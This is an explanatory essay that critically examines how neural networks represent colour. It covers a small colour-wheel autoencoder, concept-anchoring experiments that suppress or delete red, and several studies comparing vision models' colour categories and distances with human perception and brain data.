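The remaining remedy is to choose better stimuli. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later version of the work by Dujmović and colleagues, concludes that researchers will have to manipulate images to remove the confounds. This is fairly easy with colour. Pure red, green and blue are equally far apart in RGB but not in CIELAB, so a network that copies its input will space them equally, while one that matches human perception will not.

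## A very small autoencoder that draws the colour wheel

A network with 197 adjustable numbers can produce a colour wheel. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer called the bottleneck. A researcher who publishes as z0u trained it in *Experiment 1.2*, one of a series of public notebooks. The code is short enough to trace each feature of the resulting plot to the data, the design or the training. Training explains less of the plot than it appears to.

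### The experiment

z0u generated the colours in HSV, with hues one degree apart, full saturation and two levels of value, 0.9 and 1. In *Experiment 1.1*, the notebook that prepared the data, z0u explained that random RGB values might not be ideal for learning a structure such as the colour wheel, whereas HSV makes it possible to vary hue alone. z0u then left out the band from teal to blue. This removed 91 of the 360 hues, about a quarter of the wheel, and left 538 colours for training.

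The network received each colour as three RGB numbers. Its first half, the encoder, fed them to 16 hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. Two further weighted sums reduced the 16 results to a pair of numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), and the network divided both by the pair's length:

ẑ = z / √(z₁² + z₂²)

The second half, the decoder, used another 16 hidden units to turn ẑ back into RGB. Training minimised the mean squared error, the squared difference between output and input averaged over the three channels and all the colours. The 500 training steps took about a second.

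The final error was 0.0162. A network that ignored its input and always produced the average training colour would have an error of about 0.16, about ten times higher. The trained network's copies were still rough, with a typical channel off by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When z0u plotted ẑ for the training colours, the points formed a ring in colour-wheel order, with a gap between teal and blue. z0u concluded that the network had "clearly learned a circular representation", and took the gap as some evidence that it had learned a structured representation of hue. The ring's rotation differed between runs, but the order and the gap stayed the same.

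### The ring is already in the input

Two fixed weighted sums of the RGB values are enough to lay out the hues in a ring:

u = (2R − G − B)/√6
v = (G − B)/√2

| Colour | R, G, B | u | v | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0, 0 | 0.816 | 0 | 0° |
| Yellow | 1, 1, 0 | 0.408 | 0.707 | 60° |
| Green | 0, 1, 0 | −0.408 | 0.707 | 120° |
| Cyan | 0, 1, 1 | −0.816 | 0 | 180° |
| Blue | 0, 0, 1 | −0.408 | −0.707 | 240° |
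| Magenta | 1, 0, 1 | 0.408 | −0.707 | 300° |

All six colours are √(2/3), or about 0.816, from the centre, and neighbours are 60° apart. They form the hexagon you see when you look at the RGB cube along its black-to-white diagonal, which is the same hexagon as in the PCA plot of raw RGB values. The hues in between lie along the hexagon's edges, at angles within about 1.1° of their HSV hues.

If we divide the vector (u, v) by its length, as the network does with z, the hexagon becomes a circle. The dim and bright versions of each hue also land on the same point, because multiplying a colour by 0.9 multiplies u and v by 0.9, and the division cancels this. Two sums and a division therefore produce a complete colour wheel without any training.

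The encoder could copy this recipe exactly. Three of its hidden units could pass on R, G and B, which are never negative, and the last layer could compute u and v. Training still had to find weights that do something similar, because random weights will often put all the colours on one side of the centre, and the division then squeezes them into an arc. An untrained network might well not show a full wheel. But the input already contained the loop, so training only had to find a good angle from which to view it.

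The fixed recipe even separates hue from brightness better than the trained network does. The notebook prints the coordinates of three plotted points, which give angles of −44.1° for bright red, −42.7° for dim red, and −41.6° for a dim red one degree closer to yellow. Dimming red by a tenth therefore moved its point by about 1.4°, while changing its hue by one degree moved it by about 1.1°, though shifts this small are invisible on the plot.

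### Unit scaling makes any plot round

Dividing by the length puts every point at a distance of 1 from the centre. Random numbers would also land on a circle after this step, so the ring's roundness isn't evidence of what the network learned. z0u acknowledged that the scaling had probably helped. According to the project's overview page, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, the network learns the wheel but "needs some help" from explicit normalisation. A switch in the code can turn the scaling off, but the notebook only shows runs with it on.

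Once every point is at the same distance from the centre, only the angles can vary. The plot could still have shown the order of the hues, their spacing and how much of the circle they fill.

### Why the order had to come out right

The order of the hues follows almost automatically from the network's ability to reproduce its input, although it looks like the most impressive part of the result because the network had no hue labels.

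The encoder is continuous, meaning that a small change in the colour causes a small change in ẑ. This is because its steps are taking weighted sums, replacing negatives with zero and dividing by a length, which are all continuous provided the length is not zero. If the network also reproduces every hue perfectly, each hue must have its own point on the circle. The decoder receives only ẑ, so it would give the same output for two hues that shared a point, and at least one of the outputs would be wrong.

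As the hue changes smoothly from red through orange towards yellow, the point ẑ moves along the circle in one direction. It cannot turn back, because it would cross positions it had just left and two hues would share a point. It therefore passes through the hues in their usual order, and with the complete set of hues it returns to red after exactly one lap. If the teal-to-blue band is missing, the hues form an open arc, but the same reasoning fixes their order. In both cases, the result must be either the colour wheel or its mirror image.

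A continuous encoder that keeps the hues distinct must put them in colour-wheel order. Once we know that the network reproduces hues well, we therefore learn almost nothing new from seeing them in that order, even though six colours in random order would match the wheel only one time in 60.

The argument has limits, since z0u's network did not reproduce its input perfectly. Some of the error was unavoidable because the colours varied in brightness as well as hue. A circle has only one dimension, so no continuous mapping could give every colour its own point. But this accounts for little of the error. A network that got every hue right and always output a brightness value of 0.95 would have an error of only about 0.001. The remaining error is large enough that the ring could have small folds, where neighbouring hues share a point. Merging more distant hues would cause much more error. If red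 and green shared a point, for example, the best output would be a colour halfway between them, with an error of about 0.17 for each.

The argument also requires hues close enough together to connect the colours. A network trained on only six isolated colours can put them around the ring in any order, and a flexible enough decoder can still reproduce all six.

### The gap and the missing controls

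z0u left out the teal-to-blue band to see whether the network would leave a corresponding gap, which would suggest that it was organising the space and not just memorising colours. However, the plot contains only the training hues. Since z0u passed no colours from the missing band through the network, none could appear in the plot, whatever the network had learned. The ends of the remaining arc might have moved together and closed the gap, but that was unlikely. One end is a bluish green and the other is close to pure blue, so the decoder has to produce very different colours for them.

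A better test would be to pass the missing hues through the trained network and check whether they land in the gap in the right order and whether the decoder reproduces them. "Experiment 1.1" describes a design like this, with a band of hues left out of the training set but included in the test set, but z0u did not apply it here. Success would still have been weak evidence for learned structure, because the fixed projection also puts the missing hues in the gap in the right order. It would mainly have shown that the encoder interpolates sensibly between its training points.

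z0u did repeat the training, though the notebook doesn't give the number of runs. It has no plot of the untrained network, no comparison with a fixed projection, and no measurement of the spacing around the ring. The spacing is the biggest omission, because neither the scaling nor the continuity argument determines it. Measuring it would have shown whether the ring was closer to the even hexagon of RGB or to the uneven spacing of CIELAB.

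Of the five claims people base on such pictures, the experiment clearly establishes that the ring is present. It also shows that the network uses the ring, but only because the decoder has no other input. It gives very little support to the claim that training produced the structure, and it doesn't test whether the structure matches human perception.

### Building the wheel into the training objective

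In the experiments that followed, z0u set out to produce the wheel instead of waiting for it to appear, which changes what a wheel is evidence of. Structure is imposed if somebody specified it in the data, the design or the training objective, and found if it appears without being specified. Found structure is evidence of how networks organise information on their own, while imposed structure shows what a network can accommodate and what people can do with the result.

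*Experiment 1.3* widened the bottleneck to three numbers and removed the automatic scaling. In its place, z0u added two penalties to the training objective, with adjustable strengths a and b:

loss = reconstruction error + a · mean[(‖z‖ − 1)²] + b · mean[z₃²]

The first penalty pulls each activation to a distance of 1 from the centre, and the second pulls it onto the plane where z₃ = 0. When both penalties are zero, z₁² + z₂² = 1, which is the equation of a circle. The objective therefore specifies the circle, and the hues are in order around it because of continuity.

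z0u began training with twelve pure hues, then added the rest, and then added darker colours in three further phases. Meanwhile, z0u weakened the pull towards the plane and strengthened the pull towards the sphere. The bright hues ended up around the rim of a dome, with darker colours towards its top. z0u noted that the final shape was very sensitive to settings such as penalty strengths.

Later versions encoded each colour as four numbers. The surface of a four-dimensional sphere is three-dimensional, so it has room for every RGB colour, including the greys. z0u applied the pull towards the plane only to vivid colours, added a repulsion term to stop points bunching together, and pinned red to (1, 0, 0, 0). The LessWrong post *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization* describes how the first repulsion term pushed points off the sphere in straight lines while the unit-length term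 pulled them back. The total loss reached almost 10,000, compared with about 1 without repulsion. Measuring the repulsion by angle, so that it acted along the surface, removed the conflict.

*Experiment 1.8* comes closest to a controlled comparison, as it trained networks with every combination of five such terms. Without the repulsion term, the points bunched on one side of the sphere. Without the terms for unit length, they bunched in the middle. Without the term for the plane, the hues spread into other dimensions, and without the anchor, red settled somewhere else. The notebook describes one of the unit-length terms as encouraging a circular wheel "rather than hexagonal". When z0u used only one of the two unit-length terms, the result looked more like a cube. This fits the explanation that the input colours form a cube and the penalties round it off.

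The five extra terms can be on or off in 32 combinations. z0u ran 31 of them, all with the same random seed, and left out the one with no extra terms. That run would have shown what a plain autoencoder does with colours, which matters most for telling whether the autoencoder finds the wheel without help or the extra terms impose it.

### Crumpled colour wheels

z0u initially expected that a network would learn a cleaner wheel if it started with the six primary and secondary colours and saw the others later. About a quarter of these runs went wrong. The hues settled in the wrong order during the first phase, and when the other colours arrived, the network could not rearrange them into a smooth shape. z0u called the results "crumpled". In *Experiment 1.7*, the network saw colours of every kind from the start, and z0u reported that it never crumpled.

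z0u's explanation is that six points contain too little information about how to unfold the space, whereas with the full set any step towards a crumpled layout immediately raises the reconstruction error. The continuity argument points the same way. With only six colours there are no hues in between to force an order, so several arrangements can reproduce the training data. When the intermediate hues are present, a wrong order makes distant colours share points or forces sharp jumps that a small network can't easily produce.

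But the evidence is rough. The notebook gives the failure rate as "(25%?)", apparently an estimate from memory, without the number of runs. z0u also changed the repulsion term from straight-line distance to angle in the same notebook, so the data may not be the only reason the crumpling stopped.

In the LessWrong post, z0u concluded that the wheel "emerged not because we forced it", but because the network had received just enough signal to organise itself. That is a fair description of the order of the hues, which no penalty specified, but less so of the circle. *Experiment 2.2* says more accurately that z0u had "guided" the network to use the colour wheel.

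### Suppressing and deleting a colour

The notebooks led to a paper in December 2025. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested whether it is useful to know in advance where a network will put a concept. They trained 60 colour autoencoders for each experiment, with automatic scaling to unit length. For colours labelled as red, the training objective included the penalty

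1 − ẑ · r, where r = (1, 0, 0, 0).

This is zero when the activation points exactly along the first axis. Another penalty pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes.

The method's main practical attraction is that it needs few labels. Each network trained on 96,064 examples, of which on average only 83 (0.09%) had the label "red". The labels were also noisy, since even pure red received one only 8% of the time. But the examples came from a grid of 512 distinct colours, so each colour appeared almost 190 times, and a label on one example of pure red also affected how the network represented all the others. Exact repetition is rare in text, so the same share of labels might achieve less there.

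Fraser and Wielopolski then intervened on the trained networks in two ways. The first, suppression, removes the part of an activation that points towards red while the network is running:

ẑ′ = ẑ − α(ẑ · r)r, where α = max(0, ẑ · r)

The second, deletion, permanently sets to zero all the weights into and out of the chosen dimension. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for several colours, all of which had an error of 0.00 beforehand.

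| Colour | Suppress red | Delete red's dimension | Delete it after reserving it for red | Delete the hue plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the decoder turns red into middle grey, the error is 1/4, and if it produces a random colour, the expected error is 1/3. Suppression and deletion produced errors close to these values, so the network could effectively no longer reconstruct red.

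Deleting red's dimension also destroyed cyan, because cyan lies opposite red on the same axis of the wheel. Suppression doesn't affect cyan, because α is zero for any colour on the far side from red. Lime and purple are a quarter-turn from red, so they have no component along its axis. The fixed projection gives the same pattern without a network. Deleting u turns red and cyan grey but doesn't change lime, purple or the greys, since u is zero for all of them. For this part of the experiment, the algebra of RGB can reproduce most of what the anchored network does.

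Deleting red without harming cyan is harder, because no rotation of the RGB cube gives red its own axis. Fraser and Wielopolski added a fifth dimension, more layers and further penalties that pushed every other colour out of red's dimension. In *Experiment 2.9*, z0u recalled that an earlier attempt had removed far more than red. The version in the paper removed red and left cyan intact, which makes it the paper's strongest evidence that training can rearrange concepts into a form convenient for people.

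Reserving a dimension was also less reliable. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity as the share of the variation in damage across colours explained by their similarity to red. Across the 60 runs, this averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression in the simpler networks, but 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for deletion in the five-dimensional ones. For both designs, the table shows results from the most selective network on a shortlist drawn from 60, so a typical network would do somewhat worse, especially at deletion.

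The last column of the table shows the effect of deleting both dimensions of the colour wheel. The network could no longer reproduce any vivid colour, but it still reproduced black, grey and white. z0u had already seen this in *Experiment 2.7*, where every output turned grey. Red, green and blue became nearly black, while yellow, cyan and magenta became nearly white. The RGB cube explains this too. With hue gone, only a colour's position along the black-to-white diagonal remains, which is a third of the way up for the primaries and two thirds for the secondaries.

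This is direct evidence that the network depends on the plane for hue and for little else. But the test is easy to pass in this autoencoder, because the decoder receives only four numbers and the training objective put hue in two of them. Larger networks can carry the same information by several routes, so deleting one route may not remove the information.

### Is it better to design structure than to look for it?

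Interpretability research usually searches a finished network for concepts, but this can miss things. *SCA2*, a follow-up project that aims to extend the method to transformers (the type of network behind most language models), points out that a concept may be spread over several redundant directions. Suppressing the ones a researcher has found may leave the others working. If training puts a concept in a known place, nobody has to search for it, and z0u hopes that related concepts will gather there too. Fraser and Wielopolski add that the concepts most relevant to safety are probably a small fraction of those in a large model, so fixing the location of a handful need not disturb the rest.

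The colour experiments support part of this case. All 60 runs of each main experiment produced the intended layout, and the networks that Fraser and Wielopolski selected still reproduced colours almost perfectly. A person can therefore choose part of a very small network's geometry without visibly harming its performance. This is relevant to the practical side of the standard set by Sharkey and colleagues, who count finer control of a network as one of the goals of interpretability.

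The colour wheel contributed little to that control, because knowing the direction of red was enough to suppress it. Fraser and Wielopolski also trained a network with red pinned in place but no penalty pushing vivid colours into a plane. Suppressing red still worked, raising its error by 0.23 without affecting the other colours. They included the wheel because it made the plots easier to read.

People also did much of the organising. Fraser and Wielopolski adjusted the penalty strengths by hand while watching the geometry develop, and found no fixed strengths that worked. Their success therefore depended on knowing what the layout should look like and being able to see when it went wrong. Both are easy for colour but would be much harder for a concept such as deception.

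Fraser and Wielopolski write that their experiments benefit from RGB data, in which similarity and labels are unambiguous, whereas in language, similarity depends on context and labels are subjective. z0u has also conceded that colour's built-in geometry may make it uniquely suited to the approach. The derivation above suggests that this is right. Red, cyan and the greys occupy convenient positions in the RGB cube before training starts, and most of the penalties only had to rotate and round off that existing arrangement. Nobody knows of a comparable geometry for honesty or malice, so a method that works on colour may have to create in language much of the order that colour already has.

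## Colour in networks trained on photographs

Networks trained on photographs learn to name the objects in a picture, match it with a caption or fill in missing parts. They don't have to reproduce colours one at a time, as z0u's autoencoder did, but their input is still RGB pixels, so a ring of hues in such a network could again be a copy of the input. To show that a network organises colour as people do, an experiment has to find cases where the similarity people see between colours differs from the similarity of their RGB values, and check which one the network matches.

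Human colour perception differs from RGB in two ways that might also appear in networks trained on photographs. People sort hues into categories such as green and blue, although hue varies smoothly in RGB. They also see some colour differences as larger than others that are the same size in RGB. Experiments give fairly good evidence that training shapes colour categories in these networks, but conflicting evidence on whether the networks' distances between colours match human perception.

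### Category borders that stay in place

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) borrowed a method from research on animals. In 1971, Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colours to one of three samples, then showed them new colours and noted the hues at which the pigeons switched from one sample to another. When Wright and Cumming changed the training colours, the pigeons still switched at similar hues, which suggested that pigeons see colour in categories.

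De Vries and colleagues applied the same idea to ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 kinds of object. They replaced the layer that classifies the objects with a new one that had four to nine outputs. They trained only this new layer, on images of the word "color" printed on grey, with a narrow band of hues for each output. Then they showed the network words in every hue and recorded which output was strongest. They did this 900 times, shifting the bands slightly each time.

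When the training bands moved, most of the borders between the network's outputs largely stayed where they were, and the borders from all the runs clustered at seven places around the hue circle. This would be expected if the network represented hue in categories. If it represented hue as an even continuum, each border would fall about halfway between the training bands of its two outputs and would move with them. The borders' movement overlapped by 74% with a simulation in which a network was trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with one in which the borders simply followed the bands. It differed significantly from both, so the network's representation of hue was only partly categorical.

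Psychologists often study categories in people by measuring reaction times. Networks have no reaction times, so de Vries and colleagues measured how quickly a new output layer could learn, since two hues from the same category should be easy to put under one label. They started with 100 random sets of seven borders. For each set, they briefly trained an output layer to give the same label to hues just inside the two ends of each interval, and scored the set by how well the layer did. An evolutionary search then kept the ten best sets, recombined borders from the better ones to make 90 more, and repeated this for 40 generations. Twelve such searches found almost the same borders as the original method, except between green and turquoise, where the original method had not found a sharp border either. The searches took only the number of borders from the original method, not their positions,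 so the agreement is good confirmation of the original result.

Ten people, including two of the paper's authors, did a similar task on a tablet. In each of 1,225 trials, they matched a coloured ring to whichever of seven discs looked most like it. The borders between their colour categories, like the network's, tended to stay in place when the disc colours shifted. In both people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in green. But the experiment's significance test covered only the agreement among the ten people, and the evidence that they match the network is that two sets of plots look alike.

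Pixel distances don't easily explain the uneven widths. Along each edge of the RGB cube, equal steps in hue are equal steps in RGB, so preserving those distances alone wouldn't lead a network to divide the reds and yellows more finely than the greens. The corners of the cube might still have created borders, so the researchers also took hues from a circle inside the cube. The borders were noisier at first, but matched the originals once the test images also varied in lightness.

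### When the categories fail to appear

The journal's reviewers asked under what circumstances a network would not develop colour categories, so de Vries and colleagues ran the test on three more networks with the same architecture.

| Network | Does it follow the order of the hues? | Are the borders stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to recognise objects | Yes | Mostly |
| Trained to tell natural from man-made scenes | Not in a human-like way | A few |
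| Trained on objects, with the hues of each image randomly shifted | No | No clear borders |
| Untrained, with random weights | Yes, with much noise | A weak tendency |

The scene network was trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and therefore on the same range of colours. De Vries and colleagues told the reviewers that stable categories did not emerge in it. In the article they are more cautious, acknowledging some straight borders that did not divide the hue circle in a human-like way. The comparison therefore supports the view that the training task affects colour categories, but perhaps not that categories are completely absent without object recognition.

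With random hue shifts, a banana might be blue in one image and pink in the next, so hue no longer helped to identify objects. The pixels still contained the full loop of hues, but the network's last layer did not preserve their order. This bears on the suspicion that any ring in a network is a copy of its input. The untrained network roughly preserved the hue order, but training with shifted hues removed it, so a trained network keeps the order only if colour is useful.

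Some of the network's colour borders probably come from the photographs. The researchers took the highly saturated pixels from more than half a million ImageNet images and sorted their hues into seven clusters, without using a network. Many, but not all, of the borders between clusters fell close to the network's borders. The researchers also attached new output layers at earlier points in the network and found similar categories in the first stage, although the border between cyan and blue became much stronger later. This is consistent with early layers picking up which colours are common and later layers keeping that structure if it helps with the task.

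The result also held for most other architectures. In their reply, de Vries and colleagues wrote that colour categories were prevalent in all of them, but the article's appendix describes one network, VGG-19, as an exception. They suggest that its small filters may suit it better to edges than to coloured surfaces.

### How much can raw pixels explain?

In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) tested 28 networks against human colour names, with a simple rule based on pixel values as a baseline. For each network, a linear classifier learned to find the odd one out among four shapes that were identical except for the colour of one. Akbarinia then gave the classifier sets with no correct answer, in which two shapes had the colour being tested, such as a bluish green, one was a typical green and one was a typical blue. If the classifier picked the blue shape,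 the test colour counted as green. Akbarinia repeated this for every pair of eight basic colours and compared the results with human names for 209 Munsell chips, which are standardised colour samples.

The baseline rule gives each chip the name of the typical colour nearest to it in RGB. It agreed with people on 68% of the chips. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects also scored 68%, and the best object-recognition network scored 76%, so learning to recognise objects added at most eight percentage points on this test. Akbarinia nevertheless argued that pixel values are not the main cause of the categories, because the baseline's accuracy fell to a third when only confident answers counted, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. That suggests the networks have sharper categories, although confidence may not mean the same thing for a distance rule as for a trained classifier.

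CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, did much better. Its image layers alone reached 89%, and having it choose between phrases such as "This is a red shape" raised this to 95%. Captions contain colour words, so people supplied some of this structure. CLIP is therefore good evidence that a network can acquire human colour categories, but weaker evidence that vision alone leads to them.

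Akbarinia also compared 24 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same mostly indoor photographs, but for different tasks. Their best scores ranged from 16% to 82%; guessing among the eight names would be expected to score 12.5%. Networks trained on semantic tasks such as object classification did best, and those trained to estimate depth or other three-dimensional properties did moderately well. Those trained on flat image tasks, such as removing noise or finding two-dimensional edges, did much worse than the RGB rule.

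Scene classification was among the tasks that led to human-like categories, which seems to contradict the scene control in the earlier experiment. Akbarinia used the results to question whether object recognition has a unique connection to colour categories. But the two scene tasks were probably quite different. The earlier control only required telling natural scenes from man-made ones, which a network may be able to do with little information about hue.

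The two studies also differ on where categories begin. De Vries and colleagues found them in the first stage of ResNet-18. Akbarinia found no categorical effect in the first layer of any network, and found the best match with people in the middle layers. The researchers trained different classifiers on different colours, so the difference may come more from the tests than from the networks.

### Graded colour names

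People don't divide colours as sharply as these tests require. A reddish orange belongs partly to red and partly to orange. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared networks with a model of such partial membership called COLIBRI, which its developers based on a survey of 2,496 people. COLIBRI has 86 categories that combine hue, saturation and intensity. A colour's membership in one of them is the product

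μ(hue) × μ(saturation) × μ(intensity),

where each μ runs from 0 to 1. Every colour therefore has a list of 86 memberships, and the distance between two colours is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

Igali and Shamoi used 330 Munsell chips, shown both as flat patches and as shaded spheres. They tested eleven vision transformers, networks that divide an image into pieces and process them together. They used RSA to compare each network's distances with COLIBRI's, then used a partial correlation to remove what both sets of distances shared with perceptual distances calculated from CIELAB. The table gives results for six of the networks.

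| Encoder | What it learned to do | Category score, spheres | Raw correlation, patches | Raw correlation, spheres | After the control, patches | After the control, spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Rebuild hidden parts of images | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Give matching outputs for views of one image | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B | Name the objects in ImageNet | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
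| CLIP-B | Match images with captions | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Match images with captions | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Match images with captions | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The masked autoencoders (MAE) scored highest on every graded measure. On the spheres, the best score among the other encoders was 0.58 before controlling for CIELAB and 0.28 after, from two different networks. OpenCLIP's score on the spheres fell to about zero after the control, so its agreement with COLIBRI was no more than their shared resemblance to CIELAB would predict. On flat patches, OpenCLIP still scored 0.16 after the control.

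The category scores hardly differed between encoders. Igali and Shamoi calculated them by grouping each encoder's activations into clusters and measuring how well the clusters matched each chip's strongest COLIBRI category. This discards most of the information about partial membership, so an encoder that matched the graded COLIBRI distances perfectly would score little higher for doing so. Suppose one colour is 0.6 orange and 0.4 red, and another is 0.4 orange and 0.6 red. Their COLIBRI distance is only 0.08, but their strongest categories differ. A pure orange is further from the first colour, at 0.17, but has the same strongest category.

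The chips also made the category scores imprecise. They provided a strongest example for only 50 of the 86 categories, often with very few chips each, and the confidence intervals overlapped. MAE-large's interval, 0.29 to 0.41, includes six of the other ten encoders' scores, and the remaining four fall just below it. A separate measure of how tightly each category's chips cluster didn't clearly separate the encoders either. The masked autoencoders scored fairly low on it, so their lead comes from gradual relations between colours rather than tighter categories.

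### Did the masked autoencoders learn human structure or keep the pixels?

Igali and Shamoi control for CIELAB distances but not RGB distances, which is a serious gap. COLIBRI calculates hue, saturation and intensity from RGB values, and masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing pixels. COLIBRI and the autoencoders could therefore agree because both stay close to RGB.

Pure red, green and blue show how this might happen. No two of them share a COLIBRI category, so every pair has the maximum distance of 1. They are also equally far apart in RGB, but not in CIELAB. For these colours, an encoder that copied its pixels would match COLIBRI better than one that matched perceptual distance. The pixel-copying encoder's agreement with COLIBRI would remain after the control and look like human structure beyond colour geometry.

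The changes with depth support the same conclusion. Igali and Shamoi averaged the activations at each layer and recalculated the raw correlation with COLIBRI. In the caption-trained encoders, agreement was high in the input embedding and fell steadily towards the output. It also fell in DINOv2. Among the encoders trained on object labels, agreement in ViT-L dropped sharply in the middle layers and stayed low, while in ViT-B it partly recovered. Only the masked autoencoders didn't lose agreement towards the output.

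A vision transformer's input embedding is essentially a set of weighted sums of pixel values, so high agreement at that point suggests that pixels already contain much of the structure COLIBRI describes. The masked autoencoders may have shown the highest agreement because they kept this structure while the others discarded it. Igali and Shamoi similarly suggest that a network that has to rebuild pixels must preserve colour, but they present this as an interpretation because the encoders also differed in data, size and training recipe. A partial correlation that removes RGB distance, and the same test on untrained encoders, would help settle the question.

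However, preserving pixel values can't fully explain the results for all networks trained to reconstruct images. In Akbarinia's experiment, the autoencoding network was among those that failed to reproduce human categories, and that group did much worse than the plain RGB rule. If the autoencoding network had kept the distances between pixel values in a form the classifier could use, it should have come close to 68%. Perhaps filling in missing patches requires a network to represent surface colour in a way that copying a complete image does not, but the architectures, training images and tests also differed.

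The encoders ranked differently on ordinary photographs. Igali and Shamoi trained linear probes to read the colour of the main object and of the background from nearly 8,000 images. The caption-trained encoders were best on objects and the masked autoencoders on backgrounds. The caption-trained encoders were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on objects than on backgrounds, while the gap for the masked autoencoders was at most two points. A chip on its own has no competing object, so chip tests favour encoders that represent colour across the whole image.

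### Why studies disagree about the most human-like network

Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) reached a different conclusion about caption-trained networks. They compared sixteen networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours, using RSA and Gromov–Wasserstein matching, a method for pairing the colours without using their labels. According to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026), only CLIP models matched the human data in fine detail. In Igali and Shamoi's study, CLIP was well behind the masked autoencoders.

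Much of the disagreement may come from the human data. In similarity judgements, people can distinguish between large differences, for example by reporting that blue is further from yellow than from red. In COLIBRI, colours that share no category are all at distance 1, so it mainly records which colours are close neighbours. Gromov–Wasserstein matching needs the differences between large distances as well, because it identifies each colour from its distances to all the others. A network could therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other even if neither study is wrong.

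Controlling for CIELAB can also lower the scores of networks that match similarity judgements. An encoder that closely reproduced CIELAB distances would do well on those judgements, but the partial correlation would remove most of that agreement. This can't fully explain CLIP's lower rank, since CLIP was already behind before the control. The ranking also depends on the images used. On raw agreement, CLIP-B ranked ninth of eleven when the images were flat patches and fourth when they were shaded spheres.

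Ehab and colleagues studied the smallest colour differences that people can detect. For each of 18 reference colours, they used the standard colour-difference formula to mark the region of colours that people can't tell apart from it. They sampled 250 colours inside the region and 250 just outside, then checked whether the 250 colours that an encoder placed nearest to the reference were the ones inside. The score was the number of colours in both the nearest 250 and the inside 250, divided by the number in either. Among more than 50 encoders, the best scored about 0.22, which the researchers interpreted as weak agreement with human vision.

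But choosing 250 of the 500 colours at random would put about 125 inside the region. The two sets would then share about 125 of the 375 colours found in either, which gives a score of 0.33. The best encoder's score of 0.22 corresponds to about 90 correct choices, which is worse than chance. Weak sensitivity to colour would not explain a score below chance. Either the encoders systematically place distinguishable colours closer together than indistinguishable ones, or the calculation differed from the published description. The first seems unlikely, because Ehab and colleagues also report that many encoders' similarity patterns partly line up with the human regions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the scores are poor evidence that networks lack human-like thresholds.

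### Nine colours in the brain

Comparing networks with brain scans doesn't require colour names or ratings. In *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, Xu (2025) compared 31 vision models with existing scans of 20 people who saw nine colours. In one condition they only looked at the colours, and in the other they judged how similar each colour was to the one before. Xu correlated each model's table of similarities with each person's and averaged the results. The mean correlation across models was 0.020 for passive viewing and −0.010 for the judgement task.

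Xu emphasised that 28 of the 31 models scored higher for passive viewing, and concluded that the models don't capture the effects of the task. However, nine colours make only 36 pairs, and these aren't independent, since each colour appears in eight of them. Even if they were, a correlation between two unrelated tables would typically differ from zero by about 1/√35, or 0.17. A difference of 0.03 is very small by comparison. Averaging over 20 people reduces the noise in their scans, but not the chance effect of which nine colours they saw.

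The 31 models are also not 31 independent confirmations. If most of them arrange the nine colours similarly, whatever makes one fit the passive scans slightly better will do the same for the rest. The same caution applies to Xu's finding that caption training raised a vision transformer's score by 0.058 and lowered a convolutional network's by 0.047.

In many models, especially those with high scores, the tables showed a band that Xu identified as the symmetry of the HSV hue circle, but the averaged brain tables lacked it. Xu argued that models learn an abstract mathematical symmetry, while biological principles such as the opposition between red and green shape the brain's representation.

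The experiment can't rule out two simpler explanations. The models received RGB images, and distances between evenly spaced saturated hues in RGB already have much the same symmetry, so the models' symmetry may come from the input rather than from training. Noise alone could also hide a symmetry in the human brain data. Xu selected strongly responding points from across the whole brain, many of which may have little to do with colour, but took each model's activations from the layer that best predicts V4, a visual area. Xu also judged the pattern by eye and did not compare the brain data with a model based only on hue angle, leaving that test for future work. Adding RGB distances and an untrained network to the test would show whether the models' symmetry came from training.

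### A colour ring in a vision-language model

Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that takes both images and text, is closer to the systems people now use. The notebook *Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL*, from UKP Lab, a language-technology group in Darmstadt, used 60 plain colour images and 360 textured ones. It searched each of the model's 28 layers for a projection of the activations that places the hues on a circle. On hues left out of the fitting, the circle scored 0.92 for the plain images and 0.94 for the textured ones, against about 0.80 for a semicircle.

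The case for a closed ring is weaker than these scores suggest. When UKP Lab compared the shapes by cross-validation within the training hues, the semicircle scored higher than the circle on both sets of images, by 0.69 to 0.51 and 0.60 to 0.53. The final ranking combined the held-out score with a measure of how close the two ends of the hue range were. But this closeness was measured in projections already fitted to a circle or a semicircle, and fitting to a circle pulls the ends together. The held-out hues were also evenly spread among the training hues, so the held-out test mainly required smooth interpolation, and raw RGB values would probably do well on it too.

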